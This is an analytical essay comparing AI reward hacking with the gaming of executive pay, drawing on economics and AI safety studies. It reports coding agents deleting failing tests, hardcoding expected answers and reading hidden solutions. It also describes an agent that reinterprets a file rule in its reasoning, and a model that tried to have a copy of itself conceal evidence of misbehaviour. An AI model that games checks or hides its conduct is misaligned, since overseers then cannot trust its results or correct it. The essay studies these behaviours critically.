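These methods put incentives into training. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider whether a principal could also make a deal with a system that already has its own goals, and they compare this to renegotiating a contract. A company that wants to change an employee's contract has to offer her something better than the old one, so the old terms affect how much it must offer. A system capable of resisting changes to its reward might similarly have to be "bought out", and a designer should take that into account when choosing the first reward. They proved nothing about such deals, and they cite AI researchers who doubted that a powerful system would accept a change without resisting or manipulating it. A system that is unsure what its reward should be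 might welcome the correction without being bought out.

In 2023, Steve Phelps and Rebecca Ranson tested more directly whether language models act like the agents in the theory. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a simple online shopping task in which the model's prior training could conflict with what the customer wanted. Both models overrode the customer's objectives. GPT-3.5 adjusted more to changes in who knew what, while GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to its prior training. Both models are old by 2026 standards, so the result is weak evidence of how current ones would behave. But it suggests that a model can bring its developer's goals into a job for somebody else, much as the shop manager arrived wanting free evenings.

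Such conflicts matter more when systems act on their own. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, considers AI agents that browse the internet and serve as personal assistants or virtual coworkers. Kolt draws on both the economics of principals and agents and the common law of agency, the legal rules that apply when one person acts for another.

Economics has a simple rule for when to delegate. Suppose an AI agent saves 50 on a task but makes a costly mistake 2 percent of the time, and a person can check its work and catch any mistake for 30.

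| Cost of a mistake | Value if nobody checks | Value with a check | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 20 | Delegate without checking |
| 2,000 | 10 | 20 | Delegate and check |

If checking cost 60 and a mistake cost 5,000, the principal should do the job himself. Jensen and Meckling's founder made the same comparison when he weighed the price of an audit against the cost of the jet. Cheaper AI increases the saving from delegation but doesn't make the human checker cheaper, so checking becomes a larger share of the cost of delegating. To apply the rule, the principal also has to know the agent's error rate, here 2 percent, which is hard to estimate if he can't judge the agent's work.

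## Does reward hacking in AI repeat the gaming of executive pay?

Reward hacking means scoring well on a reward or test without doing what its designers wanted. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield retell a well-known case from a boat-racing video game. The AI company OpenAI rewarded a program for earning points, expecting it to finish the race. The program instead learned to circle and hit targets, and never finished. Its behavior clearly resembles that of Chrysler's dealers or Wells Fargo's branch staff, but it is less clear whether AI researchers had such cases in mind.

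### What do AI researchers cite as warnings?

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical office-cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and therefore closes its eyes. The paper lists six sources of reward hacking. One is Goodhart's law, which it credits to "the economics literature" and illustrates with a robot that is rewarded for using bleach and pours it down the drain. Its discussion of reward hacking doesn't mention bonuses, stock options or backdating.

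Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield knew the economics far better. They took the example of teachers and test scores from Holmström and Milgrom. They took another example from a 1994 paper by George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy, in which a garage pays mechanics for completed repairs and so tempts the mechanics to recommend unnecessary ones. Murphy had worked out the 3.25 dollar figure with Jensen, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield don't discuss chief executives in their argument. Their reference list includes one article by Jensen, written with Eugene Fama, which they cite on decision rights.

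Later work is similar. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) cites the King Midas story and Kerr's article on rewarding A while hoping for B. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) credits Goodhart, as does Wang, Tian and colleagues' survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), which builds its theory on his law. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) mentions Goodhart's own later work on machine learning, written with Hennessy, about what happens when a learned model judges people's actions.

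Some of these texts use examples from business, but not executive pay. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a hypothetical system that is rewarded for trading profits and manipulates the stock market. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares reward hacking to a corporation that finds legal ways to act immorally. In that comparison the corporation is the agent and society is the principal, so how the corporation pays its executives doesn't come up.

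AI research therefore drew on the theory of multitasking but apparently not on the corporate scandals, at least in these texts. Research on backdating would have added to Goodhart's law, because it showed how outsiders could detect the gaming and which rule reduced it.

### Duties left out of the reward

The parallel is closest when a reward omits part of the job. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a human principal values a list of attributes of the world, but the robot's reward counts only some of them. Resources are limited, and the robot keeps increasing its reward for as long as it runs.

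Their example is a social network that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being, but rewards only the first two. The model represents users' limited attention by requiring that the squares of these four quantities add up to no more than 100. Suppose the network starts with low revenue and engagement and high diversity and well-being.

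| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Robot's reward | Value to the designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The reward rises throughout, while the value to the designer rises and then falls. The damage has a limit in this example because resource use depends on the square of diversity, so pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them.

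The loss can also be unlimited. Suppose a robot runs the hardware shop and can always get more sales by neglecting the building a little more. The first such exchange adds 8 to the owner's value through sales and subtracts 1 through neglect. After that, each exchange adds half as much as the one before and subtracts twice as much.

- After two exchanges he is 9 better off.
- After four, he is back where he started.
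- After ten, he is about 1,007 worse off, and the robot's reward is still rising.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens for any reward that leaves something out, however the robot goes about its work, under two conditions. Write *s* for the state of the world, *U*(*s*) for its value to the principal and *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 for the limit on resources. The first condition is that for every level of value *u*, the set

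{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

is compact, which here means that it doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. If the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worse than *u*. The second condition is that an attribute missing from the reward can fall far enough. The principal's value then eventually drops below *u*, however low *u* is. If a unit of sales always made up exactly for a unit of neglect, the first condition would fail, and the robot could go on exchanging them without doing any harm.

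The multitasking model had a milder outcome because the manager eventually got tired and stopped, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot never tires and nobody stops it. In reality, many attributes cannot fall below a certain level, and people do switch systems off, so the theorem is better read as a warning about leaving a fixed reward in place than as a forecast. It also doesn't establish how soon the losses begin.

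One of two proposed remedies is a robot that leaves everything outside its reward unchanged, so that any gain in reward is a real gain. But the robot would have to hold constant many things that nobody has listed.

The second remedy is to let the principal change the reward at regular intervals or switch the robot off. If the robot may do anything between these checks, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. But if the robot wastes no resources, the principal can reward whatever currently benefits him most for the resources used, then revise the reward before something else would benefit him more. Each step makes him better off, provided that the robot changes the world slowly enough for him to react. In the model, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state.

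Boards already revise their targets every year, and managers hide some of their profit because they expect these revisions. The robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model doesn't look ahead to the next revision. They note that their remedy depends on the robot not hindering the human's ability to adjust its reward.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies Holmström and Milgrom's model more directly. Suppose an AI system's behaviour depends half on its reward and half on what its designer really wants, and the designer values accuracy and pleasantness at 1 each. If the reward gives pleasantness a weight of 2 and leaves out accuracy, the system acts as if pleasantness were worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 and accuracy 0.5, so the model predicts flattery. A designer can often calculate a reward model's weights before releasing a system, whereas a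 board can't observe its chief executive's motives.

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as systems use more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every pair interacts, ten tools need at least 55 checks, 10 for the tools and 45 for the pairs, and twenty tools need at least 210. A developer who can run five checks per tool would cover 91 percent of the checks for ten tools but 48 percent for twenty. These percentages treat every check as equally important, so they exaggerate the danger if most interactions are trivial.

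In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the neglect by giving AI coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. Visible tests checked each feature separately, and hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. Nearly all the agents scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, but the gap between their visible and hidden scores widened with the size of the task. Among the worst tenth of results, it grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program length.

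One agent, asked to build a compiler (a program that translates code for a computer), wrote 2,900 lines that mostly looked up stored answers to the visible tests, which is plainly reward hacking. But a program whose parts don't fit together may be an honest failure. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if many of the failures were honest. Healy had the same difficulty with damp stock, because a real loss on it looked in the accounts like one a manager had inflated on purpose.

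### Changing the record

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes reward gaming, which exploits a flaw in the rule, from reward tampering, which interferes with the process that calculates the reward. A Chrysler dealer who delayed April's sales until May was gaming his bonus. Backdating was reward tampering, because the company did not change the formula for an option's value but entered a false grant date into it.

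Amodei and colleagues explain that tampering is hard to rule out because any reward, even the score in a board game, has to be computed somewhere. A system with a wide enough range of actions could therefore alter the sensor or the scoring program. Coding agents routinely have this opportunity, because the tests used to judge their work are often files on the computer they work on.

*Breaking Bad* (2026) gave models programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The models often deleted the failing test or wrote code that simply returned the expected answer, although their instructions explicitly discouraged both. In the 2018 paper's sense, deleting the test is tampering and returning a stored answer is gaming. Since the models did both, a system that cannot succeed honestly may use whichever method is available.

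Wang and Huang conjecture that more capable systems will move from gaming their evaluation to degrading it, but their analysis is only partial. The corporate record doesn't suggest a fixed order, since companies manipulated their profits and their grant dates in the same years.

### How often do current models cheat?

In an early experiment, Denison and colleagues found tampering in only 45 of 32,768 trials designed to invite it, or about one in 730, according to *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026). In seven of those 45 cases, the model tried to hide what it had done.

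The rates in 2026 were much higher, though these studies count more kinds of cheating. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) checked how models had passed tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. Among 104 tasks that OpenAI's models appeared to have solved, it found violations in 2 (1.92 percent) for GPT-5.1 and 71 (68.27 percent) for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate then dropped sharply with the next releases, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1. The runs differed in whether a model could reach the project's history or the internet, where answers may be found, so part of the rise and fall may reflect differences in access.

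*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and tested seven agents. The share of results that judges classified as reward hacking ranged from 20.8 percent for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi's figure is low partly because more than half of its runs produced no experiments. Among the runs that did, the rate was 46.8 percent.

The two best tests of whether instructions reduce cheating gave different results. In *BAITBENCH*, a prompt that stated the rule for a valid solution lowered the average cheating rate by only about 6 points, and one model cheated more often. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), which recorded whether agents read hidden solutions or tests, stricter prompts lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 15.9 percent to 5.7 percent and then to zero. The results likely differ because the second experiment concerned files an agent can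 be told to leave alone, while the first relied on the agent to judge what counted as valid work.

Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol also complicated the work of METR, a non-profit that estimates how long a task AI systems can handle. METR's "50% time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. It defines cheating as trying to score better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. The model's estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts.

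| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measure of the model's abilities. Excluding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the longest tasks. The suite already had few long tasks, with only five of its 228 taking people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

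Together, these studies show that cheating on tests was common among leading models in 2026. They don't give a general rate, because their tasks, prompts and definitions differ, and several of the tests were designed to elicit cheating.

### Is there anything like a bonus threshold?

A manager whose bonus had a threshold and a cap could gain by moving profit from one year to another. AI training usually scores each attempt separately, so a system has no obvious way to move results between attempts. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* cites a study that found no evidence that reward-seeking models seek reward beyond the current attempt.

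Amodei and colleagues suggest capping an AI system's rewards to remove the attraction of extreme strategies. Unlike managers who had reached their caps, a system scored on one attempt has no next year to save for. Amodei and colleagues concede that a cap wouldn't stop the cleaning robot from closing its eyes.

The lump sum paid for reaching a target is a better parallel. On many coding tasks, a program gets credit only if it passes every test, so failing one test scores the same as failing them all. A system that is about to fail therefore has a strong incentive to take a shortcut, as did a Wells Fargo employee who needed one more account to keep her job.

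*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) found a similar pattern in science problems. It estimated that models used shortcuts, such as guessing a formula, in 2.2 percent of answers to easy problems, 28.3 percent of answers to competition problems and 37.4 percent of answers to problems at the frontier of research. The comparison isn't exact because different models answered the easy and the hard sets, but the differences are large.

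*Breaking Bad* tracked a signal inside the models that is associated with things going badly, and compared its strength just before a model cheated with its strength ten to twenty steps earlier. The signal had risen in 85 percent of the cheating runs. Given one cheating run and one honest run, the size of the rise would identify the cheating one 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

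These findings could mean that models cheat when they are about to miss a target or, more simply, that hard tasks leave fewer honest options. A better test would compare systems that narrowly miss with systems that miss by a lot, as Schweitzer's laboratory experiment did with people. Jensen's remedy, pay that rises linearly with performance, doesn't seem to solve the problem here, because *SpecBench* scored programs by the fraction of tests they passed and the gaps remained.

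### Where does the comparison fail?

The prosecutors in the backdating cases had to prove that someone meant to deceive, but a system can learn to hack a reward without any such intention. If its training environment has a bug, Amodei and colleagues write, then to the agent this is "simply how the environment works". Some behaviour in 2026 was harder to excuse. METR reports that OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Investigators can often read a model's reasoning as it works, whereas an executive would probably not write down a plan to get around a rule. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, an agent told not to read the contents of certain files decided in its written reasoning to run them, since the rule only mentioned reading. However, a model's written reasoning may not reflect everything that produced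 its behaviour, and the internal signal in *Breaking Bad* is evidence of a state that precedes cheating, not of a motive.

Complicit boards have no exact equivalent either. Some outside directors profited from lucky grants, whereas a developer whose model cheats in training ends up with a worse product. The developer could still gain from publishing a high score, as Wells Fargo's executives did when they told investors about cross-selling. In METR's case, OpenAI instead gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning and reported bad incidents. But the contract allowed OpenAI to block conclusions based on confidential information, and METR warned readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight. An AI judge may be a closer equivalent to a friendly board. Wang, Tian and colleagues describe how models and the systems that score them can adapt to each other during training until they share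 blind spots.

Courts could fine or imprison executives, but they can't fine a model, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought outside penalties would be difficult to carry over to AI. A reporting rule could still bind the developer. Like the two-day rule for option grants, it would have to remove the opportunity for gaming, for instance by requiring the developer to keep tests out of the tested system's reach.

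The largest difference is how easily the principal can change the reward. Tesla's dispute over one pay plan lasted seven years. A developer can rewrite a reward without the system's consent, run the same task a hundred times and plant a weakness to see whether the system exploits it. Amodei and colleagues called such planted weaknesses "trip wires", and *BAITBENCH* is essentially a collection of them. Heron and Lie, by contrast, had to infer backdating from share prices around thousands of grants.

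But changing the reward doesn't immediately change a trained model. The shop manager stops favouring sales when the owner withdraws her bonus, whereas a model keeps its habits from training even in work that brings no reward. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, received no reward for its results in METR's tests. Wang, Tian and colleagues cite evidence that such habits can spread to new tasks and survive later safety training.

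The fall in violations with GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 may mean that developers corrected the behavior within one generation of models. But METR had warned in June that a model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. It added that outsiders can't settle this by testing a finished model before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.
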